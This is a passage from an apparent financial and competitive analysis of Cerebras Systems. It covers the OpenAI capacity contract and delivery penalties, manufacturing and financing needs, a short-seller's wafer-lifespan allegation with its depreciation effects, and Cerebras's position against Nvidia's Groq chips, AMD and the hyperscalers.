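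Cerebras has some room for delay before it misses its 2027 forecast. To triple total revenue, it needs roughly $2.15 billion from its cloud business. At the price OpenAI pays, that means running an average of 240–320 megawatts over the year. The table assumes that Cerebras starts 2027 with 75 megawatts and builds up steadily to 600 over six months.

| When the build-up finishes | Average capacity in 2027 | Enough for the forecast? |
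|---|---|---|
| End of June, as planned | about 470 MW | Yes |
| End of September | about 340 MW | Barely |
| End of December | about 205 MW | No |

If the 700 megawatts include power for cooling, the capacity customers pay for would be smaller, perhaps by a sixth. A three-month delay might then make Cerebras miss the forecast.

### What happens when capacity is late?

OpenAI's contract divides the capacity into tranches, or blocks, each with its own delivery date. If Cerebras misses a date:

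1. After 30 days, service credits begin to reduce OpenAI's fees. The companies haven't disclosed the rate.
2. After 90 days, either company may cancel the late tranche.

Cerebras has disclosed that credits began accruing on 1 October 2026, before adjustment for excused delays, which the contract doesn't hold against Cerebras. It must therefore have missed a delivery date around 1 September, and the right to cancel that tranche would have started around 30 November. If 30 days were excused, both dates would be 30 days later.

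Cerebras says the capacity that could become cancellable in 2026 is less than 5% of the total. If the total is the 750 megawatts OpenAI has committed to buy, that is less than 37.5 megawatts, worth about $1 billion over the life of the contract. ServerNews reports that neither side had canceled anything by the November earnings call.

The 5% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers only the period to the end of the year, and a tranche due after about 2 October can't become 90 days late until 2027. Cerebras was due to supply OpenAI with 250 megawatts during 2026, but OpenAI's third-quarter payments of about $72 million suggest that only 32–43 megawatts were running. With cloud revenue flat in the fourth quarter, Cerebras could end the year about 200 megawatts behind. Much more of the contract could then become cancellable between January and March, unless the companies changed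 the schedule when they expanded their agreement in the third quarter.

OpenAI would have little reason to cancel if it still wanted fast computing. Cancelling would mean waiting for another supplier to find scarce power and giving up the warrant shares tied to that capacity. Cerebras might itself want to cancel a tranche if a site had failed and the credits kept growing.

In most cases, then, the cost of a delay is postponed revenue. A 200-megawatt shortfall would postpone $110–150 million of revenue for each month it lasted, and Cerebras would also owe the service credits.

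### Can the factories keep up?

Cerebras plans to raise its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026. In August, it said that Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS, three of the contract manufacturers that assemble its systems, had added production lines. It also said it had secured the wafers it needed from TSMC, but did not say how many.

To fill its new data centers, Cerebras would have to increase production about tenfold. If it has 600 megawatts left to fill and cooling takes a sixth of the power, the remaining 500 megawatts could run about 20,000 wafers in the older CS-3 or 11,500 in the CS-4, which uses more power per wafer. Cerebras probably made no more than 1,300 machines in 2025, judging by its hardware sales and its spending on its own cloud. It would have to make 9 to 15 times as many, mostly by the middle of 2027, while still supplying its hardware customers.

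The wafers should be easier to buy than the custom power and cooling parts that every machine needs, because Cerebras doesn't use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which is in short supply. A shortage of any one of the custom parts could stop production.

Cerebras has little finished stock. Its inventories fell from $89 million at the end of March to $33 million at the end of June. It doesn't count machines in its own data centers as inventory, so part of the fall may come from installing more machines there. Even so, it will have to build most of the hardware it expects to sell in the fourth quarter.

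The move to the CS-4 in the first quarter of 2027 makes it harder to increase production, because factories have to switch to a new design while they expand. Cerebras also has to avoid being left with old parts. In the first quarter of 2026 it recorded a $2.3 million charge for surplus, obsolete and scrapped inventory, mainly because of the coming generation change. Production of the CS-5 should begin around the middle of 2027, so the CS-4 may be the newest model for only a few months.

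Cerebras's core gross margin on hardware fell from 42% in the first quarter to 39% in the second. Feldman attributes the low margin to the cost of expanding production, and denies that too many wafers are defective. His explanation is reasonable, because factories often spend more per machine while they are adding production lines, but Cerebras doesn't publish the share of wafers that work. If he is right, the margin should recover once output has grown.

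Cerebras's overall gross margin was 41% in the third quarter, according to ServerNews, slightly above the 38–40% core margin the company forecast in August. Cerebras is aiming for about 50% in the near term and 60% in the long term. In August, Komin projected that the margin would move toward 60% or more in 2027, according to *CBRS SHAREHOLDER INVESTIGATION* (2026), a notice from Levi & Korsinsky, a law firm looking for shareholders to represent.

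### Paying for the machines

Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, of which $685 million was restricted. It could also borrow up to $850 million through a credit facility. In the first half of the year, it used only $47 million of cash on day-to-day operations but spent $549 million on property and equipment.

That spending will have to rise steeply. SemiAnalysis estimates that the parts of a CS-3 cost $450,000 per wafer. At that price, filling 500 megawatts would cost about $5.2 billion with CS-4s or $9 billion with CS-3s. Cerebras's $7.9 billion of unrestricted cash would cover only the CS-4s. Neither total includes rent, fitting out the buildings, or capacity beyond the 700 megawatts. Customers' payments will cover part of the cost, though OpenAI has already paid for some of its computing through its loan.

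Wheatley reports that Feldman told analysts Cerebras was evaluating its financing options, but doesn't say which ones. Selling new shares would dilute existing shareholders more now than at the listing. To raise $2 billion at the 4 December price of $105.36, Cerebras would have to issue 19 million shares, compared with 11 million at the listing price.

Cerebras could instead borrow against its machines and customer contracts. Its lenders would depend on OpenAI's ability to pay, which investors were questioning in early December. The lenders would also want the machines to last longer than the loan.

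### Do the wafers wear out after two years?

On 28 October, Culper Research announced that it had bet against Cerebras's shares, according to EconoTimes' *Culper Research Discloses Short Position in Cerebras Systems* (2026). Culper, which profits if the shares fall, also published a report alleging that Cerebras's wafers fail after about two years. The shares closed 5.7% lower that day.

ServerNews' *Culper Research* (2026) gives the alleged lifespan as 1.4–2.3 years, compared with the 3–5 years Cerebras stated in its listing documents. Culper disputes that Cerebras's custom connector can handle the wafer and its circuit board expanding at different rates. It claims that Cerebras instead keeps the wafers hot by making them do useless calculations when they have no real work. It says an idle CS-2 uses 70% of its maximum power and an idle CS-3 uses 80%, and that this constant load wears out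 the chips.

Culper supports the claim with accounts from users who said their machines had failed earlier than expected. It also disputes Feldman's 2018 statement that Cerebras had invented the material in its connector. Culper says the material is a 40-year-old product from Paricon Technologies, and that a Cerebras employee confirmed an outside supplier provides it. This bears on Feldman's credibility but not on how long a wafer lasts, since an old material could be more reliable than a new one.

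Any customer with a power meter could check the claim about idle power, but confirming it wouldn't prove that the wafers fail early. Repeated heating and cooling also damages electronics, so a steady load might protect a wafer. A busy machine runs near full power anyway, so the useless calculations would add little wear in a data center that OpenAI kept fully occupied.

Culper can have little evidence about how most of Cerebras's current machines age. About three-quarters of the hardware revenue Cerebras has recorded since the start of 2024 came after the end of 2024. Most of the machines it has sold were therefore less than two years old when Culper published its report. The failures that users described may have involved the older CS-2, which has a different wafer.

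Cerebras does not appear to have published a direct reply. Levi & Korsinsky quote two of Feldman's earlier statements, but neither addresses Culper's figures. In June he said that the problems of thermal expansion, power and cooling had been "solved years ago", and in August he said that reliability on this scale takes "millions of system hours of production hardening". His November comment on defective wafers does not address the figures either, because it was about how many wafers work when new.

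No independent data on failure rates seem to be public. The closest substitute is Cerebras's spending on warranty repairs and replacements, which was $12.8 million in the first quarter of 2025, or 6% of the previous year's hardware revenue. A year later it was $3.0 million, or less than 1%. The fall is weak evidence against widespread early failures. But Cerebras said in 2024 that its warranties lasted only one or two years, so these figures would not include a machine that failed after 2.3 years. They would also exclude machines in Cerebras's own cloud.

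The buyers in Abu Dhabi have had large numbers of machines since at least early 2024 and were still ordering more in 2026. They would probably know if the wafers routinely failed within two years, so their orders are modest evidence that the wafers don't, though some of the new machines could be replacements.

### What a shorter life would cost

A machine that wears out sooner costs more for each year of use. If Cerebras spends $450,000 on a CS-3 and spreads the cost evenly over four years, it records $112,500 of depreciation a year. If it spreads the cost over two years, it records $225,000 a year.

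The table compares those costs with the revenue each wafer might generate under OpenAI's contract, assuming OpenAI takes the service for four years and pays $6.7 million a year for each megawatt the machines use. On those terms, a CS-3 would bring in about $167,000 a year, and each wafer in a CS-4 would bring in about $290,000 because it uses more power.

| Life of the machine | Depreciation per year | Share of CS-3 revenue | Share of CS-4 revenue |
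|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $90,000 | 54% | 31% |
| 4 years | $112,500 | 68% | 39% |
| 3 years | $150,000 | 90% | 52% |
| 2 years | $225,000 | 135% | 78% |

If Culper were right, Cerebras would lose money on every CS-3 it used for OpenAI, even before paying its staff. The CS-4 would make a small profit if it lasted as long as the CS-3 despite running at twice the clock speed. Cerebras would also have to replace machines partway through the contract, which would take more cash and more of its factories' output.

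Culper also questions Cerebras's accounts. In early drafts of its listing documents, the company assumed that data center equipment would last 1.5–3 years, but later changed this to 3–5 years, according to Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman's *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Investigation* (2026), a notice from another law firm seeking clients. Culper alleges that the change inflated gross margins in the first half of the year.

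Moving from the middle of the old range to the middle of the new one cuts yearly depreciation by 44%. Under the old assumption, Cerebras's core gross margin for the first half of 2026 would have been about 39% instead of 43%. The difference will grow as Cerebras fills its new data centers, because depreciation will make up a larger share of its costs.

Cerebras may have had good reason to change the estimate. In accounting, a machine's useful life ends when it is no longer worth running, even if it still works. The earlier range may have reflected how quickly Cerebras expected to replace each model, and OpenAI's contract of three or four years gave it a reason to keep machines in use longer. But the contract also makes durability more important, because Cerebras has promised service for longer than Culper says a wafer lasts.

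## Does the deal change Cerebras's position against Nvidia?

The Microsoft deal has changed Cerebras's position against Nvidia very little so far. Nvidia is hundreds of times larger, and Microsoft is still installing Nvidia's newest GPUs. Cerebras and Nvidia compete directly only in fast inference, and Nvidia now sells a specialized chip for that too. The two companies have also been partners since 1 December.

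### How much larger is Nvidia?

Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, 466 times Cerebras's core revenue of $230.9 million for July to September. At that rate, Nvidia takes about two and a half days to bring in the $2.85 billion that Cerebras expects in 2027.

| | Cerebras | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter | $0.231 billion (core) | $107.6 billion (data center) |
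| Growth from a year earlier | 70% | 110% |
| Gross margin | about 41% (core) | 74.9% (whole company) |
| Growth forecast for next year | about 200% | about 75% (whole company) |

The gap has widened because Nvidia grew faster than Cerebras over the past year. In the same quarter of 2025, Nvidia's data center revenue was about 380 times Cerebras's revenue.

Cerebras expects to start catching up with Nvidia in 2027. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reported that Nvidia had raised its growth forecast for the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%. If both companies meet their forecasts, the ratio of Nvidia's annual revenue to Cerebras's will fall by about 40%. But in dollars, Nvidia would pull further ahead. Its revenue for the last three quarters of the current fiscal year should total about $342 billion, including its forecast for the final quarter.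 Growth of 75% would add more than $250 billion to its annual revenue, and Cerebras's 2027 forecast is about 1% of that increase.

Nvidia's market share depends on which chips one counts. Comparing Nvidia with AMD and Cerebras gives a rough minimum for its share among companies that sell AI chips to others. According to Dolphin Research's *AMD (Trans)* (2026), a transcript of AMD's August earnings call, AMD expected total revenue of about $13.0 billion for July to September. Even if all of that had come from AI chips, Nvidia would have had 89% of the three companies' combined revenue. AMD also sells chips for personal computers and game consoles, so Nvidia's share among the three is probably higher.

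That 89% leaves out Broadcom and the chips that Google, Amazon and Microsoft design for their own data centers, so it is not a share of all AI computing. Nvidia's figure also includes networking equipment as well as processors.

Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If the Microsoft deal were worth a hypothetical $500 million, it would equal less than 1% of that amount.

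Microsoft also shows no sign of replacing Nvidia's chips with Cerebras's. Microsoft Azure and Oracle were among the first clouds to run Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest data center platform, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

### Where the two companies compete directly

Fast inference means generating answers for each user much faster than a standard AI service, usually at a higher price. The size of its market is hard to estimate because AI developers sell fast and slow versions of the same models and rarely publish separate sales figures. Nvidia's data center revenue figures don't show it either, because they are broken down by type of customer.

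Cerebras's own sales give a minimum size for the fast inference market. Its cloud business, which is largely fast inference, is bringing in about $580 million a year and has nearly quadrupled in 12 months. A shortage of data center space is limiting its growth, so demand is probably higher. The market doesn't have to be large for Cerebras to do well. If customers' spending on fast inference equaled 1% of Nvidia's current data center revenue, it would be $4.3 billion a year, or one and a half times Cerebras's 2027 forecast.

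Some customers appear to value speed highly. Xie and colleagues reported in May that Anthropic charged six times its normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was meant to be 2.5 times as fast. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, put 80% of its April AI spending into that mode, and many of its engineers refused to move to the next version of the model because it had no fast mode.

Cerebras asks its customers to accept less output from each machine and charge more for it. A company that charges six times as much can give up as much as five-sixths of a machine's output and still earn the same revenue from the machine.

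But the example is weaker evidence for Cerebras than it first appears, because GPUs can reach the speeds involved. Claude's fast mode peaked at just over 100 tokens a second and later slowed to about 70, compared with 40 for the standard mode. Customers have shown that they will pay a lot to go from 40 to 100 tokens a second, but they may not pay as much again to reach 1,000. SemiAnalysis is also an unusually heavy user of coding tools.

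GPUs are quickly getting better at serving users at these moderate speeds. Xie and colleagues found that Nvidia's GB300 systems produced 20 times as many tokens per GPU as the older H100 when each user received 40 tokens a second, and 100 times as many at 120 tokens a second. Each new generation of GPUs could therefore take over some of the work that now seems to need special hardware, leaving Cerebras with the customers who want the highest speeds.

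### Nvidia's Groq chips

Nvidia is also pursuing those customers. In December 2025 it paid $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a startup that designs inference chips, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. In August, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that the resulting product had entered full production. Groq 3 LPX is a rack-scale system with up to 256 small chips called LP30s. It works alongside Vera Rubin GPUs, which process the prompt. The LP30s then help generate the answer.

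Like Cerebras, Groq gets its speed from SRAM, but it spreads that memory over many ordinary-sized chips instead of one wafer. The table uses Xie and colleagues' chip figures, the maximum size of a Groq rack, and the CS-4's three-wafer rack.

| | Nvidia Groq LP30 | Cerebras wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 0.5 GB | 44 GB |
| Connection to other chips | 1,200 GB/s | 150 GB/s (CS-3), 300 GB/s (CS-4) |
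| Memory per rack | 128 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory for roughly $1 million | 25 GB | 44 GB |

The racks hold almost the same amount of fast memory, so Nvidia's system shares Cerebras's main weakness. The weights alone of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, take up 800 GB, which would fill more than six racks of either kind. Cerebras seems to offer more memory for the money, though that comparison uses round-number prices from May.

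Nvidia has the advantage in connections between chips, since an LP30 can exchange data with other chips eight times as fast as the whole wafer in a CS-3 can. That makes it easier to keep users' caches in the GPUs' larger memory and pass intermediate results back and forth as the model writes. Groq's design is also easier to extend. Xie and colleagues report that Nvidia plans to stack extra SRAM on a later Groq chip, the LP40, which would be harder to do with a whole wafer.

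Artificial Analysis measured Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX at 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model, with 100,000 tokens of context. That context is about as long as a typical request from a coding tool, and long requests are a weak point for Cerebras. Nvidia says its system is four times as responsive as rival platforms for such work. Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras at 981 tokens a second in May, but on a model more than 30 times larger, so the results don't show which company would be faster on the same model.

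Cerebras still had a lead in practice at the end of 2026. Its machines had been serving OpenAI's customers for most of the year, while Nvidia announced full production of Groq 3 LPX only on 24 August. The first announced customer for LPX was Nebius, a specialist cloud company. Nvidia's Dion Harris said the Nebius racks would start operating later in the year, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026). In early December, it was not clear whether they had.

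Cerebras may not keep that lead for long with Microsoft. Microsoft already rents computing from Nebius and might be able to get Groq capacity there too. Its data centers also already run the Vera Rubin systems that the Groq racks extend.

### Rivals that are also partners

Nvidia is only one of the companies competing with Cerebras for hyperscalers' spending. Google and Amazon can use their own chips, TPUs and Trainium, instead of buying from Nvidia or Cerebras. TPUs will also compete with Cerebras inside Oracle's cloud. Cerebras has announced no deal with Google.

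AMD is a more conventional rival to Nvidia than Cerebras is. Its third-quarter revenue forecast was 56 times Cerebras's core revenue, and in August it expected its data center business to double and then more than double again by 2027, according to Dolphin Research. Microsoft's July agreement with AMD covers large-scale inference, so AMD may get much of the money Microsoft wants to spend on reducing its dependence on Nvidia.

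Amazon and AMD have no chip that can match the speed a Cerebras wafer gives a single user, so Cerebras is useful to them as well as a threat. Each combined system for disaggregated inference also includes some of Amazon's or AMD's own chips. Without Cerebras, a customer who wanted very fast answers might go to Nvidia for everything.

Cerebras claimed in August that its partnerships with AMD and AWS made it the leader in disaggregated inference. The partnerships have helped it reach customers who would hesitate to buy from a small company. But the partners gain from Cerebras only while they lack a fast chip of their own. AMD could license one, as Nvidia did with Groq, and would then have less reason to promote Cerebras's wafer.

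The December partnership with Nvidia is harder to explain, because Nvidia already has Groq. One possible reason is that OpenAI has committed to hundreds of megawatts of Cerebras machines whatever Nvidia does, and Nvidia would rather sell the GPUs that sit next to them than leave that business to AMD or Amazon. Nvidia may also be unable to make enough Groq racks yet.

This partnership probably matters more to Cerebras's competitive position than the Microsoft deal does. Many cloud companies already own Nvidia GPUs and could add Cerebras's wafers to them without adopting another maker's chips for prefill. The risk for Cerebras is that Nvidia can offer the same customers Groq chips instead, and Nvidia controls the GPUs that both systems need.

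### Does the GPU shortage help Cerebras?

According to Wheatley, Feldman sees an opening for Cerebras in the long waits and higher prices for GPUs, "particularly on the hardware side". The emphasis on hardware is important because Cerebras doesn't have the data center space that rental customers need.

Cerebras expects hardware sales to jump in the fourth quarter, which fits his account but doesn't prove it while the buyers and their reasons are unknown.

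Feldman has a reasonable case on price. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter, so its costs are rising faster than its prices. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year, which begins around the end of January 2027. To restore its old margin through higher prices alone, Nvidia would have to raise them by about 14%.

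An increase of that size would help Cerebras only with buyers who were already close to choosing it. For ordinary requests, a wafer serves far fewer people than GPUs of the same cost, and a 14% increase wouldn't close the gap. Cerebras's costs have risen too. Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the parts cost of a CS-3 and its companion computer by 29%, from $350,000 to $450,000, because of higher memory prices.

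The evidence on waiting times is mixed. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The size of these commitments suggests that Nvidia expects demand to stay strong, but they should also bring more GPUs to market. Nvidia's data center revenue grew by nearly $19 billion from the previous quarter, more than six times what Cerebras expects to sell in all of 2027. Customers may be waiting for GPUs, but they are also receiving far more than before.

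Hyperscalers don't seem to be waiting especially long for Nvidia's chips. They brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). That month covers only the time to get the machines running, and they may have ordered them long before. Still, Microsoft was among the first to run the new systems, so a lack of access to Nvidia's chips is unlikely to be its main reason for signing with Cerebras.

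Nvidia doesn't appear to be leaving smaller buyers short of GPUs by favoring its largest customers. Its data center revenue from customers other than hyperscalers rose 195% in a year, while revenue from hyperscalers rose by about 71%. Some small companies may still be unable to get GPUs, but non-hyperscalers as a group are getting a larger share of Nvidia's output than they did a year ago.

If the shortage ended, Cerebras would keep the customers who need speed but could lose those who only wanted computing capacity sooner. Cheaper GPUs would also make fast answers relatively more expensive. If a Cerebras service cost six times as much as an ordinary one and the ordinary price then halved, the Cerebras service would cost 12 times as much for the same speed advantage, unless Cerebras also cut its price.

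Cerebras's existing contracts would soften the effect, because OpenAI has agreed to pay for years of service. Hardware buyers have committed only to their current orders. The opportunity Feldman describes could therefore help Cerebras meet its forecasts in early 2027 without giving it a lasting source of sales. Kerravala reports that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Nvidia also plans new chips in 2027 and 2028.

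### How much does software tie customers to Nvidia?

Developers have long written AI programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and rewriting those programs for another chip can take a lot of work. This ties customers to Nvidia most strongly in research and training, where engineers keep changing the code. In inference, developers run a finished model billions of times with the same program, so adapting that program once can be worth the effort.

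People who use a model through a cloud service face almost no software barrier to switching chips, because their programs send and receive text whichever chip runs the model. A business could move from a GPU version of a model to a Cerebras version by changing a few settings, if both are available. It could move back just as easily, so easy switching helps Cerebras win customers but not keep them.

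The company running the model has to do the difficult work. Cerebras offered a limited choice of models for a long time. In May, Xie and colleagues noted that the largest model in full production on its public cloud had 120 billion parameters, and that it had never offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, two of the most popular open models of 2025. They suspected this was partly because of the cost of fitting large models into the wafers' small memory. Cerebras has since run much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, so this limit has eased.

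The software should be less of an obstacle for Microsoft than for most companies. Microsoft already runs models on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on its own Maia chips, so its engineers are used to supporting several kinds of hardware.

The flexibility of GPUs may do more than CUDA to keep customers with Nvidia. If demand for fast inference falls, a cloud company can use its GPUs for training, cheaper inference or another customer's programs. A Cerebras machine has fewer other uses, so the buyer has to be confident of needing fast inference for the several years the machine lasts.

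Kerravala, a technology analyst, argues that Nvidia's advantage has always come from the systems, software and supply chain built around its chips rather than the chips themselves. The supply chain advantage applies fully to inference, and Cerebras can't match it. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models. It could use the site to make sure new models run well on its chips as soon as they're released, although developers could still adapt them for other chips.

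Cerebras could create a similar tie through its joint design work with OpenAI. Xie and colleagues expect developers to build some models around the wafer's strengths. Those models might run poorly on GPUs. That would protect Cerebras's business with OpenAI, but it would help with Microsoft only if Microsoft ran the same models.

### A second source, or overflow?

Cerebras is too small and too specialized to be a second source, or alternative supplier, for Nvidia's GPUs in general. It could be one for fast inference, alongside Nvidia's Groq chips. Because Nvidia now controls Groq's technology, a hyperscaler that doesn't want to depend on Nvidia for fast inference has few other suppliers to choose from.

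Feldman is the most prominent supporter of the view that demand will last. In August he called the need for fast inference "endless", according to a transcript on Webull, though he has an obvious interest in investors believing it. Xie and colleagues are more independent. They had long been skeptical of chips that rely on SRAM, but wrote in May that "the wafer is here to stay". Nvidia's $20 billion payment for Groq's technology also supports this view, because Nvidia had a strong incentive to say that ordinary GPUs were enough. However, the two pieces of evidence overlap, since Xie and colleagues say the Groq deal changed their minds. 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the November results, also concluded that Cerebras was opening a wider gap in a market Nvidia dominates.

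The overflow view is that customers are turning to Cerebras mainly because they can't get enough GPUs. Few people have made this argument about Microsoft specifically. Feldman's remark about long waits is the best evidence for it, though he presented it as good news. Wheatley's report that investors worry about the size of the hyperscaler deals is also consistent with it, since a company might place small orders to fill a temporary gap. Kerravala's argument about Nvidia's supply chain implies that customers who leave because of shortages could come back.

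In this deal, Microsoft most likely wants speed rather than overflow capacity, because Cerebras is itself short of data center space with power, and GPUs handle more ordinary requests for the same money.

The arrangement may not last, because Microsoft could decide in a year or two that its own Maia 300 or Nvidia's Groq racks are fast enough. To remain a supplier, Cerebras will have to stay much faster than both on the models Microsoft's customers want to use. Its next wafer, planned for 2027, will compete with a Groq chip that Nvidia has only just started to sell.
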